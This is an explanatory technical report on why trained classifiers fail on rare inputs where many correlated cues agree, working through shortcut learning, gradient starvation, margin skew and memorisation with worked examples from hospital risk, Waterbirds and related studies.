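# Why learned models fail on rare cases where many correlated cues agree

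## What can go wrong when many cues agree

In machine learning, people fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A learned model takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns an answer, such as the name of an animal or the probability of an emergency. A cue, which researchers also call a feature, is any property of the input that helps predict the answer, such as the grass around a cow, a raised pulse, or the word "never" in a sentence. Cues are often correlated, meaning that when one is present, the others are more likely to be too.

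In this report, a stacked case is an input in which many correlated cues point to the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. The literature has no settled name for such inputs. A model that does very well on ordinary inputs can be badly wrong on a stacked case because it reacts too weakly, reacts too strongly, or follows the wrong cues altogether. This can happen even though stacked cases look easy. A doctor who finds eight warning signs in one patient, for example, is usually surer of the diagnosis than a doctor who finds two.

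### Training lowers an average

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Software averages the loss over many examples, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that average, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step, typically many thousands of times, is called gradient descent. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes minimising the average loss, known technically as empirical risk minimization, as the standard way to train.

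Training does not require a model to use every cue. If cows nearly always stand on grass, a rule based on the grass and a rule based on the cow's shape give the same answer on almost every training photograph, so their losses are almost the same. Such cues are redundant, meaning that any one of them is enough on most training examples. Grass is also a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer true. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that this kind of training picks up any cue that suffices to tell the training classes apart, regardless of how it fits with the other cues that define the object. A model can therefore score well using only one or two of many cues.

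### Eight warning signs

Log-odds make it easiest to see what a model loses by ignoring cues, because evidence adds on that scale. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has about +3, and 5% has about −3. When pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer, each one adds its own amount to the log-odds, regardless of the others. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 0.7% to only 1.8%, but raises a risk of 50% to 73%.

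Suppose a hospital records eight warning signs, and the true log-odds of an emergency are −5 plus the number of signs present.

| Signs present | Log-odds | True risk of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | +3 | 95% |

Suppose a model uses only two of the eight signs, say fever and a fast pulse. It must predict the same risk for a patient with only those two signs as for a patient with all eight. Training pushes that prediction towards the average risk among training patients with fever and a fast pulse. Most of them had two or three signs in all, with true risks of 4.7% and 12%. If 60% had two signs, 30% had three and 10% had four, the average is about 9%. Depending on the mix, the model predicts a risk of around 5–12% for the patient with all eight signs, whose true risk is 95%.

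This error is under-response. The right answer depends on how many cues are present, but the model uses too few of them to determine that. Its probabilities can still pass an ordinary calibration check. For example, among all patients with fever and a fast pulse, it predicts a 9% chance of an emergency, and about 9% turn out to be emergencies. The error appears only when someone checks the patients with many signs separately.

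### The same signs as copies

Whether a model should add up all the available cues depends on where those cues come from.

If the eight signs are like eight alarms wired to a single sensor, they go off together or not at all, and together they carry one piece of evidence, worth +1. The log-odds for a patient with all eight are now −5 + 1 = −4, a risk of 1.8%. A model that learns each alarm's weight separately finds a weight of +1 for every alarm. Each weight is correct taken alone, because patients with that alarm do have log-odds one unit higher than patients without it. But the model then adds the eight weights, gets −5 + 8 = +3, and predicts a risk of 95%. This mistake is called overcounting, which means treating correlated cues as separate evidence and becoming too confident.

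| What the eight signs are | True risk with all eight | Model that reads two signs | Model that adds all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate pieces of evidence | 95% | 5–12% | 95% |
| Eight copies of one piece | 1.8% | 1.8% | 95% |

The two-sign model in the bottom row was trained on the copied signs, and it is exactly right there. Using few cues is a fault only when the unused cues would have added something. The patient has all eight signs in both rows, but the rows differ in how the signs relate to one another and to the emergency. Most real cues fall between these two cases. A fever and a raised white-cell count overlap as evidence of infection without being copies, so the total worth of eight such signs would be somewhere between +1 and +8, and the true risk anywhere between 1.8% and 95%. A model can learn the true risk within that range only from cases in which some signs are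 present and others absent, or from enough patients who had all eight.

### When the cues point the wrong way

In both versions of the hospital example, the signs point towards an emergency, and the question is how strongly. Cues can also agree on the wrong answer.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top labels included "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or above, with no mention of an animal. Sand, water and open sky are correlated with each other, and all of them suggest a scene without cattle. This is misdirection, in which the model's preferred cues all support the wrong answer while the reliable cue, here the animal itself,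 supports the right one. Two photographs only illustrate the problem, and nobody outside the company could inspect how the service reached its labels. But in the same paper, a classifier that Beery and colleagues trained on wildlife-camera images made errors on 19% of images from camera sites it had seen in training and 41% of those from new sites.

Misleading cues that are too weak to change a model's answer individually can change it when they agree. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model whose cues are independent once the label is fixed. If a cue agrees with the label with probability ρ, training gives it a weight equal to the log-odds of ρ, and the model chooses the label with the larger total weight. For a picture of a car, suppose the car's shape matches the label 99% of the time, while the background and a nearby object each match it 95% of the time.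 The shape then has a weight of 4.6, and the other two have weights of 2.9 each. If only the background or only the nearby object misleads, the other two cues outweigh it. If both mislead, their combined weight of 5.9 exceeds the shape's 4.6, and the model gives the wrong answer with about 78% confidence.

That answer is reasonable given the training data, where the shape was sometimes wrong too. But it fails on every picture where the car is clearly visible and the background and the nearby object both mislead. UrbanCars, a benchmark that pastes together a car, a background and a nearby object, has this structure. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the object agrees with the type of car 95% of the time. If the background agrees as often and the two vary independently, both mislead in one picture in 400. In Alavi's experiments, an ordinarily trained network got 20% of pictures right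 on its worst combination of car, background and object.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A group that makes up one picture in 400 has little effect on an overall score. The usual test of a model is its accuracy on new examples drawn in the same way as the training set. If a group makes up 1% of those examples, it can lower the score by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets all of them wrong. In the hospital, if one patient in a thousand has all eight signs, a model that calls all of these patients safe lowers its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

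Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst combination of bird and background. This 60.0% is its worst-group accuracy, which *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, calls the most common measure of robustness to misleading correlations.

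The gap between accuracy on ordinary test images and accuracy on the worst group can be much larger when there are more cues. Alavi added four artificial marks to photographs of cats and dogs (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each agreeing with the label in 95% of cases. The trained network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0.0% on its worst group. If the marks vary independently, all four disagree with the label in about one image in 160,000, so the training set of 8,000 images probably contained no such image.

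Worst-group accuracy is only useful if someone knows which groups to check. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of sick above healthy. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. Patients without a drain are the ones in danger, because they have not been treated yet, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so those cases dominated the overall score. The drain is a single cue and gives only two groups to compare, whereas ten yes-or-no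 cues would give 1,024, most of them with few examples or none.

### How rare a stacked case is

In the stacked combination, all ten cues are present. How often it occurs depends heavily on how correlated the cues are. This report's own calculation gives a sense of scale.

If ten cues are independent and each is present in 10% of cases, all ten occur together with probability 0.1^10, or once in ten billion cases. No training set of ordinary size would contain such a case.

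Cues usually share causes, however. One infection raises temperature, pulse and white-cell count, and one storm brings wind, rain and low pressure. A standard way to represent this gives each cue a hidden score and counts the cue as present when the score passes a threshold. Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, use the construction for nerve cells that receive common input, and *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) uses the same mathematics for borrowers who default together. Here the score of cue i is

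√0.5 · F + √0.5 · Eᵢ

where F is a common factor that all ten cues share and Eᵢ is noise belonging to that cue alone, both drawn from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. The threshold is 1.28, which a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time.

For a given F, the ten cues differ only in their separate noise terms, so they are independent. Each is present with probability Φ(F − 1.81), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.81 is the threshold divided by √0.5. The chance that all ten are present is that probability raised to the tenth power. In a typical case, with F = 0, each cue has a 3.5% chance of being present, and all ten almost never occur together. At F = 2, each has a 57% chance, but all ten occur together only 0.4% of the time. At F = 3, which about one case in 740 exceeds, each has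 an 88% chance and all ten occur together 29% of the time. Averaged over all values of F, weighted by how often each occurs, the chance that all ten are present is 0.16%, or about one case in 620.

That is about 16 million times as often as independence would predict, and the correlation required is not extreme. Macke and colleagues' results imply that, for cues present 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25 between the yes-or-no cues. Any two cues appear together in about 3% of cases, compared with 1% if they were independent.

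The exact figure deserves little weight, because correlations between pairs of cues do not determine how often all ten occur together. Suppose that a single cause switches on all ten cues at once in 2.7% of cases, and that otherwise each appears independently 7.5% of the time. Each cue is still present in 10% of cases and every pair has the same correlation as before, but all ten now occur together about seventeen times as often. Even so, more than 97% of cases lack at least one cue. With the Gaussian common factor, about 60% of cases have none of the ten cues, and a training set the size of Waterbirds would contain about eight examples with all ten.

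## Theory of why training settles on one or two cues

Training often gives most of the weight to one or two cues. This happens even in a linear model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How redundant cues share the output

A linear model multiplies each cue by an adjustable weight and adds the results. Suppose the right answer y is either +1 or −1, and every cue agrees with it throughout training, so that cue i has the value sᵢ·y. The number sᵢ is the cue's strength, which measures how large the cue is in the input, not how reliable it is. For example, a background that fills most of a photograph is a stronger cue than a beak that covers a few pixels.

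Gradient descent starts here with every weight at zero. At each step it changes a weight by an amount proportional to the remaining error multiplied by the value of that cue. All the cues feed into one output, so the remaining error is the same for all of them. The weights therefore grow in the ratio s₁ : s₂ : s₃ and so on, and at any moment wᵢ = c·sᵢ, where c is the same for every cue. A cue's contribution to the output is its weight times its value, or c·sᵢ² in size, so its share of the output is

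sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A cue's contribution to the output grows with the square of its strength, because a stronger cue gets a proportionally larger weight and the model then multiplies that weight by a larger value. Two cues of strengths 3 and 1 contribute 9c and c, so the stronger one supplies 90% of the output. The choice of loss affects how fast c grows but not these shares.

Enough weak cues can together outweigh a strong one. Suppose a linear model uses one cue of strength 3 and five cues of strength 1. If all five weak cues disagree with the strong cue on a new input, the strong cue outweighs them by 9 to 5. With ten weak cues, the balance would be 10 to 9 in their favor. How much a linear model relies on a few cues therefore depends on how many cues there are and how their strengths compare. Eight equally strong cues would each supply an eighth of the output.

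### Penalties that concentrate weight and penalties that spread it

These shares depend on the training method, because many different weights fit the training data exactly. With strengths 3 and 1, any weights that satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 produce an output of exactly +1 or −1 on every training example. The weights 0.3 and 0.1 do this, and so do 0 and 1.

Gradient descent from zero arrives at 0.3 and 0.1, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Many practitioners also add a penalty on that sum to the loss, known as an L2 penalty or weight decay. It favours spreading weight across cues, because two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead, so splitting a weight in two doesn't reduce it. The L1 penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the cue that gives the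 most output per unit of weight, which here means weights of 1/3 and 0. Even with strengths of 1.01 and 1, the first cue supplies 100% of the output under an L1 penalty, compared with 50.5% under an L2 penalty.

Small starting weights can act like an L1 penalty in a network with more than one layer, because such a network multiplies weights together. In a minimal example, the weight on cue i is uᵢ² − vᵢ², where uᵢ² and vᵢ² both start at a value α. The weight itself then starts at zero. Gradient descent changes uᵢ at a rate proportional to uᵢ, so growth compounds like interest, and stronger cues get a higher rate. With very small steps, the weight follows

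wᵢ = α(e^(sᵢτ) − e^(−sᵢτ))

where τ increases as training goes on. The smaller α is, the longer the compounding lasts before the output reaches its target, and the further the strong cue pulls ahead. The table gives the results for one cue of strength 3 alongside one or ten cues of strength 1.

| Training method | Share of one weak cue | Combined share of ten weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model from zero, or a very small L2 penalty | 10% | 53% |
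| Two-layer example, α = 0.01 | 2.9% | 26% |
| Two-layer example, α = 0.000001 | 0.007% | 0.07% |
| L1 penalty | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom two rows, ten weak cues that all disagree with the strong one have almost no effect. Relying on several cues helps when they are noisy. A model that uses only one of eight equally good thermometers keeps all of that thermometer's noise, whereas averaging all eight cuts the error variance to an eighth if their errors are independent.

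### Gradient starvation

These calculations assume that every cue is present in every example, but in practice some cues are much more common than others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) analysed what happens to a rarer cue. It introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where learning about one cue slows or stops because another has already removed most of the training error.

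In this model, every example of a class contains cue A, a fraction λ of them also contain cue B, and neither cue ever occurs in the other class. Either cue alone therefore identifies the class. Every example of the class raises the weight on A, but only those containing B raise the weight on B. In those examples A has already reduced the error, so B's weight increases less than it would if B appeared alone. B's contribution to the log-odds therefore never exceeds λ times A's, provided this is also true at the start. If training stops when A alone produces log-odds of L, an input with only B gets log-odds of at most λL.

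With λ = 0.1 and training to 99.99% confidence, L is 9.2. An input with only cue B then gets log-odds of at most 0.92, or 72% confidence, although B is conclusive evidence. Rarity alone would reduce confidence much less. In a one-layer version of the model, if B occurred just as often but always without A, confidence on B would reach 99.9% by the time confidence on A reached 99.99%, because the error on B's examples would stay large until the weight on B grew enough to reduce it.

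To test the idea, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The network clearly relied on brightness, but the test can't show whether it did so because the cue was present in every training picture or because the cue was very strong.

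*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the argument to cues of different strengths. It studied cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their parameters throughout training.

Instead of following the parameters, they followed one number for each training example, an approach that mathematicians call working in the dual space. At the end of training, this number equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer, which is a natural measure of the error left on that example. With an L2 penalty, the final response to a cue is

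(strength of the cue)² × (remaining errors, weighted by how much of the cue each example contains) ÷ (size of the penalty)

The squared strength appears here as it did in the linear model. Cues affect one another through the remaining errors. Making cue A stronger reduces the errors on the examples it shares with cue B, which lowers the response to B even though B has not changed.

A linear model with two redundant cues shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose cue B has strength 1 and there are 100 training examples per unit of penalty.

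| Strength of cue A | Log-odds that B supplies | Confidence from B alone |
|---|---|---|
| A is absent | 3.4 | 97% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 63% |

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that under cross-entropy, if two cues of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples where they occur, strengthening the stronger cue lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. If each cue occurs in its own example instead, the equations for the two cues separate and neither cue affects the other.

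The "features" in this theorem are perpendicular directions in the data, which need not match anything a person would name. Grass and cow shapes that always occur together would count as a single direction. Under squared error, a linearised network learns each direction independently. Under cross-entropy, the error on an example shrinks towards zero as soon as any direction makes the model confident, so the directions interfere with one another. But cues in the everyday sense can compete under either loss, because the formula for their shares is the same for both.

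Pezeshki and colleagues also found the effect in an ordinary small network. When they trained it on two curved clouds of points, it used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When they moved the clouds slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

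### Several sufficient cues and a network that learns half of them

Starvation favours the stronger or more frequent cue, but a network may also learn only one of two evenly matched cues. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved this in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* for what they call "multi-view" data, in which each class has several cues and any one of them is enough to identify the class. A car, for instance, can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows, though a photograph from the front may hide the wheels.

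Their introductory example has two classes with two cues each. In 80% of examples both cues of the class are present, in 10% only the first is, and in 10% only the second. The network first quickly learns one cue for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples. Once it classifies these confidently, they contribute almost nothing to further learning. The network then memorises the other 10% by their random noise, because there are too few of them for it to learn the missing cue. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new inputs.

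A small difference in the random starting weights determines which cue the network learns. In the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed, a neuron's response to a weak signal rises with the fourth power of the signal, so a small weight grows at a rate proportional to its cube. A weight that starts 10% larger than an otherwise equal one reaches full size when the other has grown only about 2.4-fold. By then, learning the first cue has removed most of the error.

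The full theorem covers k classes with two cues each, where a small fraction μ of inputs clearly show only one cue. If k is large enough, with probability close to 1 a single network classifies every training example correctly and gets between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new inputs wrong. The error is about half of μ because the network learns one of the two cues for nearly every class, and so fails on about half of the inputs that show only one. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, gets at most 0.001μ wrong (the paper's introduction gives a looser limit of 0.01μ). Networks with different random starts learn different cues, and the ensemble combines them. If each network were equally likely to learn either cue, ten networks would all miss a given cue about once in a thousand times.

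Experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fit this account. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of a standard image network, which averaged 71.7% accuracy individually and reached 76.9% as an ensemble. When they trained the sum of ten such networks as one model, it reached only 68.9%, so the extra capacity did not lead it to learn more of the useful cues. They also fed new networks one eighth of a trained network's internal signals. For the widest network in this test, accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.1%, so the signals were highly redundant.

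The theorem applies only when the number of classes, k, is very large. In the main text's example settings, the second cue of a "single-view" input has a relative strength of about k^(−0.01). For 1,000 classes that is 93%, so the cue is barely weakened. The appendix allows other settings, but the theorem does not predict error rates for a real dataset.

Its connection to stacked cases is also indirect. Inputs with every cue of their class are common and easy here, and the network gets them right. But a network that uses one cue per class gives much the same output whether or not the other cue is present, so it would respond too weakly if the number of cues mattered.

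### A shortcut can win against a perfect cue

In the multi-view model, all the cues are reliable. Even when a perfect cue is available, real networks also use shortcuts that are sometimes wrong, such as the background in Waterbirds.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied tasks in which the reliable cue predicts perfectly and is simple to use, and found that linear classifiers still relied on the shortcut. Two older explanations, both listed as common in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), therefore do not fully account for why models rely on shortcuts. The first is that the reliable cue may be noisier than the shortcut. The second is that the shortcut may be easier to learn. This second explanation relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to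 prefer easy rules over more complex ones that fit as well or better, which some researchers explain in terms of data compression.

The margin of an example is the model's output multiplied by the right answer (+1 or −1). It is positive when the model is right and larger when the model is more confident. The max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights of all linear models that give every training example a margin of at least 1. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually approaches this classifier.

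A classifier that separates cows from camels can use shape, which is a perfect cue, and background (grass or sand), which is an imperfect one. If every cow has the same shape value and every camel has the opposite value, the data contains only four distinct kinds of example, and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the failures on richer data to two kinds of imbalance, or skew.

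Statistical skew is an imbalance between the number of examples where the cues match and the number where they don't. Suppose the background matches the animal 95% of the time and both cues have strength 1. Each group's margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the product of its share of the data and the training time, so the gap between the matching and mismatching groups settles at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. The weight on the background is half of that gap, about 1.5. The weight on shape keeps growing, but only logarithmically. When the model is 99.99% confident on matching examples, the background still contributes 16% of its output on them. Reducing this to 5% would take about 600 million times as many training steps.

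The geometric skew concerns how much weight a classifier needs to fit large and small groups of examples. It affects even the max-margin classifier. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a case where each input contains a perfect cue of strength 1, a shortcut of strength B that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many dimensions of random noise. If B is 10, a classifier needs a squared weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1 through the perfect cue, but only 0.01 through the shortcut.

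A classifier that relies on the shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, the examples where shortcut and label disagree. It can fit them by adding a small multiple of each exception's noise pattern to its weights. The pattern matches itself in every dimension, so the exception's own margin rises in proportion to the number of dimensions. Other examples match the pattern only by chance, so their margins shift by an amount that grows as the square root of that number. With enough dimensions, the classifier can memorise the exceptions without misclassifying the rest.

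Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier then depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue. For n training examples with k exceptions and d input dimensions, this holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if n is large enough, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁k·log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Memorised noise does not help with new exceptions, so the classifier gets at most half of them right. In an experiment with 1,000 examples and 300 dimensions, the model fitted its training set perfectly. On new inputs, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

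The demand for small weights explains this result. The model had fewer parameters than examples, so excess capacity is not the cause. In the same setting, Puli and colleagues proved that a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use only the perfect cue, because using the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others.

### Where the assumptions break down

Most of these proofs concern linear models or networks that behave like them. In a linearised network, training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of internal features and cannot create new ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, ten copies of a linearised network reached 73.3% accuracy as an ensemble and 74.7% when trained together as a single model. Ten copies of an ordinary network did better as an ensemble, reaching 96.3%, compared with 95.0% as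 a single model. The linearised theory therefore does not capture part of how real networks come to detect one cue and not another.

The proofs also tend to assume separable classes, meaning that a model can use the cues to classify every training example correctly. The 2018 starvation analysis makes the stronger assumption that all examples with the same cues are identical. If labels are noisy or the leading cue sometimes fails, some error remains and weaker cues can keep gaining weight from it, so starvation is only partial.

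Networks can also learn cues that do not help. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies data in which a set of core cues predicts the label perfectly and the background is unrelated to it. A linear model learns to ignore the background, because the background is equally common in both classes and its effects on the weights cancel. In a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive, a neuron tends to become active mainly for one class. The background's effects then no longer cancel, and the neuron learns the background along with the core cues. The network works on familiar data but fails when the background changes. The same network can therefore use too few of the useful cues and also rely on useless ones.

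### When ignoring cues is sensible

Ignoring some cues can be sensible even when they don't exactly duplicate the ones a model uses. Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting to accidents of the training set if the dominant cues work as well on new data as on the training data. As a contrast, they imagine a network that learns chess from a book that marks each best move with a red arrow. The network can reach zero training error by following the arrows, but it could not then play from an unmarked board.

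In ordinary linear regression, a cue is worth including when leaving it out would add more error than estimating its weight. Suppose two cues each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the second has a true weight of b, and the noise in the answer has variance σ². Leaving out the second cue adds about b²(1 − r²) to the average squared error, because the first cue stands in for most of it. Estimating its weight from n examples adds about σ²/n. With r = 0.95, b = 0.3 and σ² = 1, leaving out the second cue gives better predictions on average when there are fewer than about 114 examples.

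The average doesn't show how much the error varies between unusual inputs. If the first cue is at +3 and the second at −3, the model without the second cue is off by about 1.8, even with the best possible weight on the first. If both are at +3, it is off by only 0.05, because the first cue already implies most of what the second would add.

With more cues and weaker correlations, a model that reads only one cue also makes errors when the cues agree. Suppose eight cues have equal weights and the right answer is their weighted sum. When all eight are at +3, the best model that reads only one cue predicts 91% of the correct total if each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.9, but only 56% if the correlation is 0.5.

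## Theory of why rare cases do not correct the model

A few stacked cases in the training set may not teach a model the cues it has missed, even though a model that uses only one or two cues can make large errors on these cases and gradient descent works by reducing errors. Stacked cases have very little influence on training at first. Their relative influence grows later, but a large model can then remove the remaining errors without learning the missing cues.

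### The rare cases' share of the training signal

Under cross-entropy, each example pulls on the model's output in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. At the start of training, a model typically assigns about 50% to each of two answers, so all examples pull equally hard. If stacked cases make up 0.16% of the data, as in the earlier example of ten cues with a common factor, they supply 0.16% of the total pull.

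Suppose that the model later fits the common cases almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.01, but still has an error of 0.9 on stacked cases. The share of the pull that comes from stacked cases is then

(0.0016 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0016 × 0.9 + 0.9984 × 0.01) ≈ 13%

If the error on common cases falls to 0.001, the share reaches 59%.

The stacked cases' share of the pull rises mainly because the common cases stop contributing. Averaged over the whole dataset, the pull from stacked cases rises only from 0.0008 to 0.0014, whereas the pull from all cases together was 0.5 at the start. If nothing else differed, a model would learn a missing cue from the stacked cases alone about 350 times more slowly than it learned its first cue. Training software also computes each step from a small batch of examples, and about nine in ten batches of 64 contain no stacked case.

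Noisy labels make this worse. If even the best predictions leave an average error of 0.1 on common cases, the stacked cases' share can never exceed 1.6%. Some of the common cases' errors push the output up and others push it down, so they roughly cancel over the whole dataset, but not within a single batch, where they can outweigh the small but consistent push from the stacked cases.

### Why errors on the exceptions grow at first

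When a shortcut misleads, early training makes the model worse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) analyses a network with one reliable cue and one shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction α of the training examples. β_c and β_s measure how strongly the network initially responds to training on the reliable cue and the shortcut, respectively. In a linear model, each is the square of the cue's strength.

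At the start, every example strengthens the response to the reliable cue. A fraction α of the examples strengthen the response to the shortcut, while the remaining 1 − α weaken it. The net push on the shortcut is therefore proportional to β_s(2α − 1), and the network learns the shortcut faster than the reliable cue if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

| Shortcut agrees with the label | Exceptions | Ratio β_s/β_c above which the shortcut leads |
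|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 5 |
| 75% | 25% | 2 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.11 |
| 99.84% | 0.16% | 1.003 |

Increasing the exceptions about thirtyfold, from 0.16% to 5% of the data, hardly changes the condition. If the shortcut has strength 3 and the reliable cue has strength 1, β_s is nine times β_c, and the shortcut leads whenever it agrees with the label more than about 56% of the time.

Fazla and Hashemi proved that when the condition holds, the expected loss on the exceptions first rises above the level of a coin flip, while the loss on the other examples falls. They also trained an image network on Waterbirds and tracked its response to landbirds on land. Its response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

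The same calculation extends to several shortcuts if each has its own part of the network. Suppose four shortcuts each have β_s = 0.3 and agree with the label 95% of the time, while the reliable cue has β_c = 1. Each shortcut contributes 0.27, too little to outweigh the reliable cue alone, but together they contribute 1.08. On inputs where all four disagree with the label, the output therefore initially moves towards the wrong answer.

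The theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length, in an extremely wide network that processes the two cues separately. It does not rule out the network learning the reliable cue later, when the exceptions account for more of the error.

### Fitting rare examples one by one

Late in training, the error on a rare case where many correlated cues agree pushes the model to use the cues it is missing, but also accidental details of that input, such as an oddly shaped branch in a photograph or a misspelling in a review. A large model can use these details to memorise the example, as it can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut.

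A linear model shows how the correction divides between the two. Suppose there are m stacked examples with the same label. In each, the squared strengths of the missing cues add up to S, and the squared sizes of the accidental details add up to D. The missing cues are the same in all m examples, so each example's push on them helps all the others. The details differ, so each example's push on its own details helps only itself. If the common cases leave these weights alone, the fraction of the correction that goes through the missing cues is about

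mS ÷ (mS + D)

With seven missing cues of strength 1, S is 7. If D is 300, only 16% of the correction goes through the missing cues when there are eight stacked examples, compared with 88% when there are 300. A new stacked case contains the cues but not the training examples' details, so with eight examples it gets about a sixth of the correction it needs, even though the model may already fit all eight perfectly.

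*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) measures memorisation of an example as the probability that a model trained with the example gives it its training label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If a model correctly labels a rare case where many cues agree 95% of the time when trained with that case and 10% of the time when trained without it, the memorisation score is 0.85. The score would be near 0 if the model had learned the general rule, because it could then label the case correctly without having seen it.

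Larger models can memorise more of their training data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of model size using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell whether a person had blond hair, and gender was the shortcut because few of the blond people were men. The researchers trained networks of different widths, giving the rare groups extra weight in the loss. The narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% wrong on new photographs. The widest networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of their worst group wrong on new photographs, even though their average accuracy was better.

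Using a small model helps only when training also gives rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that without this weight, small and large models both did badly on the worst group. The weight makes errors on the rare group add more to the training loss. A small model cannot lower that loss by memorising the rare examples, so it must learn a cue that works for every group.

In simulations with 3,000 training examples, the largest models did best on the worst-performing group when noise replaced the shortcut or the groups were equally large. The capacity to memorise therefore hurt only when the shortcut was informative and there were few exceptions to it.

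Sagawa and colleagues explain why rare cases do not correct the model by counting how many examples each rule leaves to memorise. Take 200,000 examples where the shortcut works and 100 where it fails, the smallest proportion their theorem allows for 100 exceptions. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise about 100 examples. In the theorem, a reliable cue with a noise variance of 1 or more points the wrong way at least 16% of the time, so a model that uses it has to memorise at least about 32,000. Each memorised example adds to the sum of squared weights, which training implicitly keeps small, so training favours the shortcut. They proved that a sufficiently large model then gets at least two thirds of the examples wrong in the group where it does worst. A model with no spare dimensions for memorising can get less than a quarter wrong.

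The proof assumes that the shortcut is far less noisy than the reliable cue, so it applies more directly to misdirection than to under-response, where the cues the model ignores might be very reliable as a group.

### When memorising is the best available strategy

Memorisation can also improve accuracy on new inputs. Feldman's theory treats data as a mixture of many types, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few types are common, and a long tail of types each appear once or not at all in a training set of n examples. Some of the types that appear once have a true frequency of around 1/n, so another example is likely to appear among the next n inputs. Others are so rare that they may never appear again. The two kinds cannot be distinguished from a single example, so a learner has to memorise both to gain accuracy on the first.

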